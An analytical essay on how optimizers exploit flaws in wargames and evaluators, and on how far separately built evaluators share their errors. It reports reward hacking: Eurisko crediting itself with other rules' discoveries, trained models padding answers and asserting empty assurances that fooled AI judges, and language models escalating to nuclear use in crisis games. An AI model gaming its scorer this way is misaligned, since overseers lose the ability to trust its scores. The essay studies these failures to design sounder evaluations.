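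The new rules defeated most of the known tricks from 1981, but the method of finding tricks still worked. In the island case, correcting game four's minesweeper rule would defeat last year's minesweeper plan. It would do much less against an adviser that can study the corrected game and search again, as Eurisko did. The organisers had repaired known flaws in public, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding the rules or scoring one plan under many rule books. Nobody entered the 1981 fleet unchanged in 1982 or scored either fleet under several sets of rules.

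Two tournaments are also a small sample. Eurisko won twelve rounds, many by resignation, and Lenat's judgement contributed to all of them. Finding the loophole didn't require a machine, since the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet. Most players still missed it, and Hobby Pages reports that conventional fleets won the other two big tournaments that year.

Lenat readily accepted that little of what Eurisko found applied to real ships. He wrote that a program that learns from a simulator is "trapped in whatever world the simulation defined". With a simulator based on Newton's physics, it could rediscover Newton's laws but never relativity. Changing the experiments inside that simulator wouldn't help, nor would adding eight more Newtonian simulators.

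### Head-on gun attacks

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI pilots from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range. Heron Systems' winning program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, by five fights to none. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulator, which they built at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL).

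Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, but Heron's program often flew straight at its opponent and fired as the two aircraft closed. The Center for Public Integrity reports that the program had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs. Banger recognised the tactic from watching those fights and tried to evade the attacks, but he never fired a shot.

Several features of the simulator probably made head-on attacks worthwhile, although the trials didn't separate their effects. The program had perfect information, according to The Next Web (2020), so it didn't have to find or track a fast-approaching aircraft with imperfect sensors. The fights were also one-on-one with forward guns only (Breaking Defense, 2020), so a straight approach didn't expose the program to a second enemy or to missiles fired from a distance. A program that misjudged the pass lost one simulated fight,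 whereas a pilot might die in a collision.

Dan Javorsek, the DARPA officer in charge, was wary of the result. "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", he said, and suggested that the AI might have latched onto a "weird digital artifact". Such an artifact would be specific to this simulator, but many games give players perfect information and put no one in real danger, so a second simulator could easily have rewarded the same attack.

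APL trained the AI opponents it developed itself against many earlier versions of themselves, partly to keep them from learning to beat only one opponent. But the physics, weapons and available information stayed the same, whereas robotics engineers often randomize the simulator itself. DeMay and colleagues also warn against "reward shaping", or giving an agent extra points for moves that look good, because it tends to encourage unintended behaviour. Instead, they mostly made the task harder in stages. That avoids errors in the extra points, but an agent rewarded only for winning can still exploit whatever the simulator wrongly counts as a win.

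Later stages of the programme changed the conditions. In a simulated exercise in February 2021, two friendly F-16s fought one enemy, with long-range missiles available (ExecutiveBiz). Javorsek (2021), in *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, planned to move from simulation to small drones, then a jet trainer, then an F-16. In 2024, a successor flew on a real aircraft, the X-62A (*DARPA AlphaDogfight*). Johns Hopkins APL says the team monitored safety and training rules in the software before the flight.

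Real flight brings back sensor errors and the danger of collision, which make a head-on pass less attractive. But to learn whether the 2020 exploit survived, DARPA would have had to run the same agent, without retraining, under the old and new conditions and compare the results. Developing new software for the new conditions doesn't answer that question. If a safety rule forbids head-on passes, their absence also doesn't show whether they would still have worked.

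### A key for every game

DARPA came closer to a direct test with Gamebreaker. *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (DARPA, 2020) announced that nine teams would use AI to measure how balanced existing games were and to find the tactics and rule changes that upset the balance. DARPA calls a game balanced if two equally skilled players each win about half the time. Javorsek, who also ran this programme, hoped to apply the methods to the Pentagon's own simulated war games. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that one team chose Command: Modern Operations, a detailed simulation of Cold War and present-day conflicts. Others chose the science fiction game StarCraft II.

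DARPA's call for proposals required every team to apply its method to at least two games of different types, such as a fantasy game and a sports game. This could show how well a method for exploiting one game works on another.

In Nextgov's *For the Military, Destroying the Earth in Games May Help to Save*, the columnist John Breeden predicted that nobody would find a "golden skeleton key" that wins every game. His example was the Zerg rush in StarCraft II, in which a player floods the enemy base with cheap troops in the first minutes. The tactic worked very well until players learned to expect it, and now they counter it easily. Few other strategy games allow anything like it.

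Breeden is probably right about individual exploits, but DARPA had asked for a method that works on more than one game. Eurisko already had such a method, at least across two versions of one game. Whether the exploit or the method matters more depends on how a government uses its games. If nine games score the same plan, an exploit has to work in all of them, so Breeden's point favours using varied games. But if a government replaces its game every year and lets the adviser study the new one, the adviser needs only a method that works on each new game.

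His argument also relies on conditions that professional wargames lack. Thousands of people play a commercial game, find its flaws within weeks and complain until the developer fixes them, whereas a government may run its blockade game only three times, in private. Commercial games also depict very different things, while nine blockade games by designers with the same training may be much more alike.

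Breeden describes how four members of the Pentagon's wargaming team played ICBM, a commercial game of nuclear war, against its developers. They lost two of three games but gained ground as they learned the game's nuances. This small example shows how much knowledge of a game can matter, since the players presumably learned little about nuclear war that afternoon.

The Gamebreaker teams had contracts worth $1 million each and were due to give final demonstrations in August and September 2021, according to Defense Daily (2020). DARPA does not appear to have published the results.

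### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Recent nuclear crisis games played by language models show how much a change in a game can alter both behaviour and scores. The models were not optimizers in Eurisko's sense, because nobody trained them on the games or picked the best of thousands of attempts.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident.

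Panda and Reddie report that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and that strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Full strategic war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

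Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine were open-ended. Leaving out games in which a model played itself, the wins were:

| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

A government choosing an adviser by its wins would have picked Claude for the open-ended games and GPT-5.2 for the games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Two games ended on the deadline with a nuclear knockout. A player who is about to lose on a known final turn gains nothing in the game by holding back, because what happens afterwards isn't scored. The plan that empties the island's stores also exploits the lack of scoring after the final turn.

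The numbers are small, and Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular crises, so he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story. Varying the scenarios revealed something that replaying a single scenario would have missed, but it didn't show which model gives better advice for a real crisis.

Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the models' training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat. If this explanation is right, the bias is in the model and will persist from game to game, whatever the rules.

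League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the games instead. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the players set their own aims, they carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red more tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

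Of these cases, this one comes closest to changing a single feature and observing the effect. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since their players could set their own goals and describe any move instead of choosing from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model and one scenario, varying both features.

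If an assigned goal does cause the escalation, the problem is likely to be common, because any wargame that produces a score has to define success. Nine games with nine different maps could all push an adviser in the same direction, and playing one of them more often wouldn't correct that. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer.

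Some of the model's behaviour stayed the same however the game was changed. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of how the war was going. The model was apparently reproducing history. So an adviser that recommends the same plan under new rules may have found a flaw that both versions share, or it may have ignored the rules. To tell which, the designers would have to check whether the plan still scores well under the new rules.

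### Exploits nobody noticed

People know about these exploits because somebody noticed and described them. Eurisko's fleets looked so odd that experienced players jeered at them, and Heron's program flew in a way any fighter pilot would remark on. The trick with the crews was much less visible. An opponent would have seen a ship survive a hit, which happens all the time, and might never have learned why if Lenat hadn't published the explanation.

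Eurisko rated its own rules of thumb by how useful they were, and Lenat caught another exploit only because one new rule's rating kept rising suspiciously. According to Johnson, the rule did no useful work but looked for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator. This exploit was in Eurisko's own scoring system, so changing the war game's rules would not have removed it.

Quirks of a single game are probably easier to notice than shared flaws, because a plan that relies on a quirk does badly in other games and somebody asks why. Suppose advisers find 100 exploits, 50 that work in only one game and 50 that work in every game. If analysts notice 80 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, they will record 40 quirks and five shared flaws. Quirks would then make up 89 per cent of the recorded exploits but only half of all the exploits found. The many quirks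 in Eurisko's story are therefore weak evidence that shared flaws are rare.

The known cases can't show how often optimizers exploit games. Published accounts may exaggerate the problem, because people are less likely to write about a program that searched a war game for months and found only sound tactics. The accounts may also understate it. Lenat was an academic who wanted people to know what his program had discovered, but a company that found an exploit like the 101-man crew in its own adviser's winning plans would have good commercial reasons not to disclose it.

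## How far separately built evaluators share their errors

Nine games whose errors have an average correlation ρ of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent games, but 0.3 was only a guess. At 0.05 the nine would be equivalent to more than six, and at 0.6 to fewer than two. Much of the dispute between the hopeful view and its opponents therefore depends on the value of ρ. Researchers have measured it, or something close to it, for computer programs, reward models, AI judges and climate models, where they could compare the evaluators with right answers or a stand-in for them.

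### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. If three programs fail independently, each on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately but used the same specification, whose ambiguities had been removed after an earlier experiment. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs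 and compared the results with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would be 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on Shape of Code, a software engineering blog. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Using programs from two universities didn't prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and the same Californian program failed with it each time.

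Some of the shared faults were simple misunderstandings. Three radar points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake. About half of all the faults they found involved two or more programs. One explanation they offer is that compilers and testing tend to catch the mistakes that only one person makes. Playtesting may likewise catch the mistakes in a wargame that only one person would make.

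In Knight and Leveson's counts, joint failures were ten times as common as they would have been if the 27 programs had failed independently. The variance formula makes this look fairly harmless. By that formula, the 27 programs are equivalent to about 18 independent ones, because most failures were solitary and a single program caused half of them. A set of evaluators can therefore be nearly independent on average and still fail together far more often than independent evaluators would.

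In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. Shape of Code compares the joint failures with the number expected under independence:

| Programs | Expected joint failures | Observed joint failures |
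|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but their coincident failures exceeded the expected number by a larger factor, at least in Pascal and Rust. The nearly identical counts suggest that the same few hundred inputs caused failures in all three languages.

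These inputs were all random, and only about one in 800 made two or more of the students' programs fail. But someone trying to make several fail at once would search for those inputs, as an adviser seeking a high average score does.

### Why strangers make the same mistake

Two models from the 1980s explain how people who never meet can produce correlated errors. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) let θ(x) be the chance that an independently written program fails on input x. Two such programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a double failure is

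mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Let θ(a) be the chance that a newly commissioned wargame badly overrates plan *a*. Suppose that θ(a) is 90 per cent for one plan in 100 and 1 per cent for each of the others. A typical game then overrates 1.9 per cent of plans. If the games' errors were independent, two games would both overrate a randomly chosen plan 0.036 per cent of the time. In this example they would do so 0.82 per cent of the time, about 23 times as often, because most games overrate the same few plans. This would happen even if the two design teams hadn't talked, copied each other or used the same data, so keeping them apart wouldn't help.

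Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to programs written by two different methods, A and B:

mean of θ_A θ_B = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If the inputs that defeat one method are easy for the other, a mixed pair can fail together less often than two independent evaluators would. This is possible because the covariance between two methods' failure rates can be negative, unlike the variance of a single method's. For example, naval designers might tend to overrate plans that neglect food, and famine-relief planners might tend to overrate plans that neglect mines. Suppose that 90 per cent of each tradition's games overrate a different 1 per cent of plans, and that 1 per cent of its games overrate any other plan. One game from each tradition would then both overrate a given plan 0.028 per cent of the time, about a thirtieth of the figure for two naval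 games.

This is the best theoretical argument for deliberately choosing different kinds of designers. It depends on the designers having different blind spots, which superficial differences may not provide. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model of joint failures that minor changes in the programmers' working environment would do little to reduce such failures. The covariance also doesn't help with a plan that fools every game of both kinds. If the famine-relief planners' game also stops on a fixed date and counts nothing afterwards, it too will reward the plan that empties the stores.

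Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for ways all their backups could fail together and then change the designs, rather than relying on chance to make the backups different. A wargame sponsor could likewise list the features that all nine games share and order a tenth without some of them.

### Reward models under pressure

Unlike the software experiments, work on reward models includes a search for shared errors, because developers select or train a language model to score well on the reward models.

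An encouraging early result came from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which used a large reward model in place of human judgement. The large model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained five smaller reward models on these labels, varying only the random seed. In the harder condition, they also reversed a quarter of the labels. A language model then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and the ensemble of five chose one.

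With the reversed labels, choosing by the mean score eventually lowered the true score. Choosing by the minimum, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, did not lower it anywhere in the range tested. When Coste and colleagues instead trained the language model on the scores, these two rules reduced the drop in true score but needed a KL penalty to prevent it completely. A KL penalty one-twentieth the size of that needed with a single reward model was enough.

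The set-up favoured the ensemble, though. The large reward model both defined the truth and supplied the labels, so apart from random noise, the data contained no systematic error for all five members to learn. By contrast, nine wargames built on one mistaken intelligence estimate would all share its error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. The researchers then compared ensembles of five models that shared a pretraining seed with ensembles of five that didn't.

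In tests on summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original language model 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3 per cent when an ensemble with shared pretraining did, and 90 per cent when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. Varying the pretraining therefore helped more than varying only the fine-tuning. In a wargame, changing only the fine-tuning seed might be like having the same designers roll the dice again, while changing the pretraining might be like having a separate team design the game from scratch.

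Even the more diverse ensembles rewarded some of the same flaws. Training against them had these effects:

- Answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 per cent in the human preference data to roughly 50 per cent.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that says little contains few errors.

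Every reward model in the ensemble rated these changes favorably, so disagreement among their scores did not signal a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had produced answers unlike those the reward models had learned from, and that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

Models built by different companies might vary more than models that differ only in their random seeds. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without giving it the answers. Its reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer yes when asked whether the solution was correct. With one evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent, then collapsed as training continued, although the reward kept rising. The model had learned to assert, and repeat, that its answer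 was the only logical conclusion.

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the scores of four evaluators from different developers, one of which was the model in training. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again. Because the average used the logarithms of the probabilities, a single evaluator could pull the reward down sharply by giving a wrong answer a near-zero probability of being correct. Few did so, and most accepted the same empty assurances. This result is the closest to a direct demonstration of the opposing view, although the evaluators were small models and the task did not involve strategy. In the single-evaluator version, showing the evaluator the true answer for 1 per cent of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

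### How many judges is a panel worth?

Researchers have directly measured how correlated AI judges' errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the nine were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

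New wording and more randomness in the answers did not change the correlation between the judges' errors, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it. Keeping only the best judge from each family made the panel less useful, because the best judges made mistakes on the same pairs.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each. They also tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling data for online shops, reports a third measurement, from 21 combinations of model and prompt.

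Afrin and Shihab audited reward models that give continuous scores, which resemble wargame scores more than right-or-wrong verdicts do. The largest panel in this audit had four reward models from three families, and they used a fifth model from another family as a proxy for the truth.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
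| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Afrin and Shihab | 4 | 0.52–0.56 (implied) | 1.5–1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

On these figures, the earlier guess of 0.3 was, if anything, slightly optimistic. With a hundred plans and nine games that are typically off by ten points, the limit on expected overstatement is 17 points at ρ = 0.21, 21 at 0.39 and 24 at 0.56, compared with 10 for independent games.

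Afrin and Shihab's audit also found that, with 32 candidate answers, using four reward models instead of one reduced overstatement of the winning answer's score by 33 per cent for one answer-writing model and 46 per cent for another. The choices improved much less, with regret falling by only 10 and 16 per cent. These comparisons are rough because the audit didn't pair the results prompt by prompt.

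More accurate evaluators seem to share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models.

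Better judges can still make a more accurate panel even if they share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues' three leading models had the highest correlation of any panel on that test, yet their majority was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the five open models with a single prompt each. The leading models made so few errors that it hardly mattered how many they shared. Shared errors matter more when an adviser searches for them, because it needs to find only one that all the judges make.

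Adding weaker judges to a panel can increase its independent information if they make different errors. The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the open models' errors, and adding five open models to six leading ones doubled the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The majority vote of all eleven was right slightly more often than that of the six leading models, but less often than that of the best three. A sponsor with eight elaborate naval games might therefore learn more from a crude game built by outsiders than from a ninth elaborate one.

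Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. This creates a separate problem for games with AI umpires. If the adviser and the umpires come from similar models, the umpires may approve a flawed plan because they would have made the same mistake.

### Two sets of games with the same correlation

The average correlation between games' errors doesn't show whether every game overrates the same plan. Suppose each of nine games badly overrates a tenth of 1,000 plans. In one set of games, four randomly chosen games overrate each of 225 plans, and no game overrates the rest. The correlation is about 0.31, and the median score is never badly wrong, because at least five games score each plan correctly. In another set, all nine games overrate the same 33 or so plans, and their other errors are scattered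 independently. The correlation is again about 0.31, but an adviser could propose any of those 33 bad plans and every game would badly overrate it.

Afrin and Shihab cite a proof that correlations between pairs of models can't determine how often all the models fail at once. In a related result, Hossain and colleagues planted errors in a small group of judges and found that the measured correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable.

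So even a government that knew ρ exactly would need to know more before relying on the limit on average overstatement. That limit depends on the variance, which ρ helps to determine, but it also assumes that large errors are rare, which might not hold in the second set of games.

### Climate models and their relatives

Climate models may resemble wargames more closely than AI judges do, because teams of experts build them over many years to represent a complicated system. Some teams share computer code, and most use similar approximations for processes too small to model directly, such as clouds. Pennell and Reichler (2011) compared the errors of 24 climate models in reproducing the twentieth-century climate and estimated that the models were equivalent to between 7.5 and 9 independent ones. Leaving out models from the same research centre didn't remove the similarity.

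Wargames also share rules and data. The 24 runs of the CSIS invasion game used one rule book, and designers often adapt a combat table from an earlier game. A sponsor could trace where each game's rules and data came from and count two games with the same loss table as little more than one. But wargamers have no record of blockades comparable to the century of measurements that climate scientists can use to see when most of their models make a region too warm.

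### How well the parallels fit

None of these figures comes from wargames, and there are reasons to expect either a higher or a lower correlation there.

A government's games probably have more in common than the students' programs did. One sponsor often supplies the scenario, the intelligence estimates and the question. This brief is similar to Knight and Leveson's specification, except that nobody can check the brief against a correct answer. Many designers and umpires have also served in the same forces and read the same doctrine. Rubel complained that the same experts repeated themselves from game to game, which is a form of correlation, though he doesn't quantify it.

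On the other hand, human umpires may be more independent than AI ones. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.16. But this comparison favours the humans, because the majority of annotators defined the right answer, so an error that most people make would have counted as correct. Measuring wargames against the consensus of experienced wargamers would hide shared errors in the same way.

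A low correlation could also mean that the games are bad. Suppose the error that all the games share has a variance of 0.3 and each game's own error has a variance of 0.7, so that ρ is 0.3. If the umpires become so erratic that each game's own variance rises to 2.7, ρ falls to 0.1. The games now look far more independent, and the maximum effective number of games, however many are played, rises from 3.3 to 10. But each game is much worse than before, and the shared error is just as large.

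The AI results apply most directly to games in which language models act as umpires. In those games, a sponsor can expect a panel of several leading models to be worth perhaps two independent judges, even if different developers built them. For games that people design and umpire, the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that a sponsor shouldn't assume independent errors, because separate construction hasn't produced them in any field where somebody has checked. The evidence doesn't establish whether ρ is 0.1 or 0.5.

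### What a measurement would need

To measure the correlation directly, a government would need several games built by separate teams for the same problem, a common scale, a set of plans and the real value of each plan. The real values are the hardest to get, and approximating them distorts the result. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in a stand-in for the truth looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If each game's errors had a standard deviation of 1 and a true correlation of 0.3, noise with a variance of 0.5 would raise the measured correlation to 0.53, and nine games would seem equivalent to 1.7 independent games instead of 2.6. Some of the high correlation in their own audit may come from this effect. Using two stand-ins with unrelated errors would remove the effect, but the two that Afrin and Shihab compared ranked answers to open-ended questions in somewhat opposite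 orders.

An experiment with an invented war would avoid the problem. The organisers could write a detailed simulation of a blockade, keep its rules secret and treat its results as the truth, as Coste and colleagues treated the scores of their large reward model. They would give nine teams incomplete reports, like those an intelligence service might supply, and each team would build its own game. The organisers could then score the same plans in all nine games and in the simulation. This would show how far shared training and incomplete information lead designers to the same mistakes. It couldn't detect false beliefs about real wars that the organisers shared with the designers, because the organisers would write those beliefs into the simulation.

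Estimating the average correlation wouldn't take an enormous number of plans. With 200 plans, a measured correlation of 0.3 between two games would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.42. But scoring 200 plans in each of nine games means 1,800 scores, which is practical only if computers or language models do most of the adjudication, and games with the same AI umpire would also share that umpire's errors.

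Rare joint failures are much harder to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail. If Knight and Leveson had run 1,000 tests instead of a million, they would have seen about one joint failure on average and might have concluded that nothing was wrong. In the invented war, the organisers could let an adviser search for plans that score well in all nine games, then run those plans through the secret simulation. This would test for the failures that matter most, but only those the adviser could find.

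## What hiding and randomizing the adjudication can achieve

An adviser can only exploit rules it knows or can guess. If the designers hide how they score plans, or choose the rules at random before each game, a plan built around one faulty rule becomes risky. These safeguards might work even if nobody has found the faulty rule.

### A reserve of hidden games

Machine-learning developers usually hold back part of their data, called the holdout, to test a finished model. The first test is fair, but if they keep adjusting the model based on the results and retesting it, the model gradually fits the holdout too. Similarly, if a government keeps nine games secret but tells the adviser every score, the adviser can gradually fit its advice to those games.

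Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found ways to reuse a holdout many times by revealing very little about it. Applied to wargames, their main method would let the adviser practise on open games while a program compares each plan's average score there with its average in the hidden games. If the averages are close, the program reports only that. Otherwise, it gives a figure with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer safely grows exponentially with the number of hidden games, provided that the number of times it catches the adviser overfitting grows no faster than the square of the number of hidden games. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, treats this cap on detected overfitting as the method's main limitation.

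Another of Dwork and colleagues' methods gives only yes-or-no answers, and its guarantee rests on a counting argument. Suppose the designers draw 1,000 hidden games independently from one source and score plans from 0 to 1. The adviser may ask up to 1,000 times whether a plan passes, but the test ends at the second failure.

1. For a plan chosen without any knowledge of the hidden games, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average in n hidden games exceeds its average over all games from that source by more than ε. The limit is exp(−2nε²). With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, or ten points out of 100, that is about two in a billion.
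2. The adviser's final plan depends on the answers it has received. There is one sequence with no failures, 1,000 with one failure and 499,500 with two. The adviser can therefore end up with at most 500,501 different plans.
3. The chance that any of those plans is overstated by more than ten points is at most 500,501 times two in a billion, or about one in a thousand.

The adviser can therefore ask a thousand questions, basing each on the previous answers, and still learn too little to fit its advice to the hidden games. If its number of failures were unlimited, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and the argument would not establish any protection.

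Nine hidden games are far too few, because the same inequality then limits the chance of a ten-point overstatement only to at most 84 per cent, even for a plan that nobody tuned. The method is practical only if computers run most of the games.

Knowing how the designers build games also helps the adviser. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than roughly n² questions from an adversary who knows the distribution the data were drawn from.

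Even a perfect holdout limits only part of the overstatement:

hidden score − real value = (hidden score − average over all games from the source) + (that average − real value)

The holdout limits the first bracket but not the second, which is the gap between the games and the war. That gap is the same however many games the designers hide. The plan that empties the stores scores 90 in both the open and the hidden games, so the program reports that the scores are close, and the adviser uses none of its allowance for failures.

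### Tossing a coin over what counts

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of hiding the criteria to Jeremy Bentham. In 1830 he argued that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would choose.

Ederer and colleagues model an employee who has two tasks. Only the employee knows which is easier, and the employer wants both done. If the employer pays equally for both, the employee does only the easier one. Under an opaque scheme, a coin toss decides which task earns more, and the employee has to divide effort between the tasks before learning the result.

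In the simplest version, the coin decides which task earns anything at all. If the employee works on both tasks, then

effort on the easier task − effort on the harder task = ln λ / (rβ)

where λ is the cost of the harder task relative to the easier one, r is the employee's aversion to risk and β is the rate of pay. Suppose the harder task costs 20 per cent more and β is 1. An employee with r = 4 puts 55 per cent of the effort into the easier task. With r = 1 the share is 71 per cent, and with r = 0.3 it is 100 per cent.

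Doing both tasks insures an employee against the coin toss. An employee who doesn't mind risk has no use for that insurance, and the toss makes no difference to them, because they value an even chance of full pay for a task as much as half pay for certain.

An adviser selected or trained for the highest average score is also indifferent to risk. If the designers draw one of nine games at random, the adviser has the same target as if they averaged all nine. They could make it more cautious by rewarding the square root of the score, so that a drop in score lowers the reward more than an equal rise increases it, or by rewarding the lowest score across the nine games.

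Caution has drawbacks. Employees want higher pay for bearing risk, and Ederer and colleagues prove that an open scheme is better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the employee isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't care enough about having both tasks done. An AI adviser doesn't need higher pay, but a cautious one may reject the fast blockade runners because of a single unfair game.

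The coin toss can also select only among things the employer measures. If it determines whether a game is scored on food or electricity, a cautious adviser will look after both, but supplies left after the last turn won't count either way.

### Robots that learn in false worlds

The best case for randomization comes from robotics. Engineers train robots in simulators because real practice is slow and breaks things, but no simulator matches reality exactly. In domain randomization, they vary the simulator's properties, such as friction, mass or lighting, during training so that the robot can't rely on any one setting.

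This has worked on real machines. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe a program trained to locate objects using only artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, explain when such training must work. They assume that there are M simulators and that one of them matches the real world, though nobody knows which. Call a strategy's loss in a simulator the amount by which it falls short of the best possible strategy there. Part of the proof is short:

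1. Suppose some strategy loses at most C in every simulator. Its losses then add up to at most MC.
2. The strategy with the highest average score has the smallest total loss, so its losses also add up to at most MC.
3. No loss is negative, so its loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most MC.

Suppose at least one of nine games is accurate, and some strategy scores within two points of the best possible in each. The strategy with the highest average score would then fall at most 18 points short of the best possible in the real war. Establishing this limit on regret requires no real-world trials.

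The rest of the proof shows that a suitable strategy exists. It has to use the history so far to identify which simulator it is in and adapt. Its loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

The theorem also requires that a strategy can get from any situation to any other in a limited time. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps, which is the worst possible rate. A robot can usually pick up a cube it has dropped, but in a wargame about an island blockade, sunken ships can't be recovered and a surrender can't be taken back.

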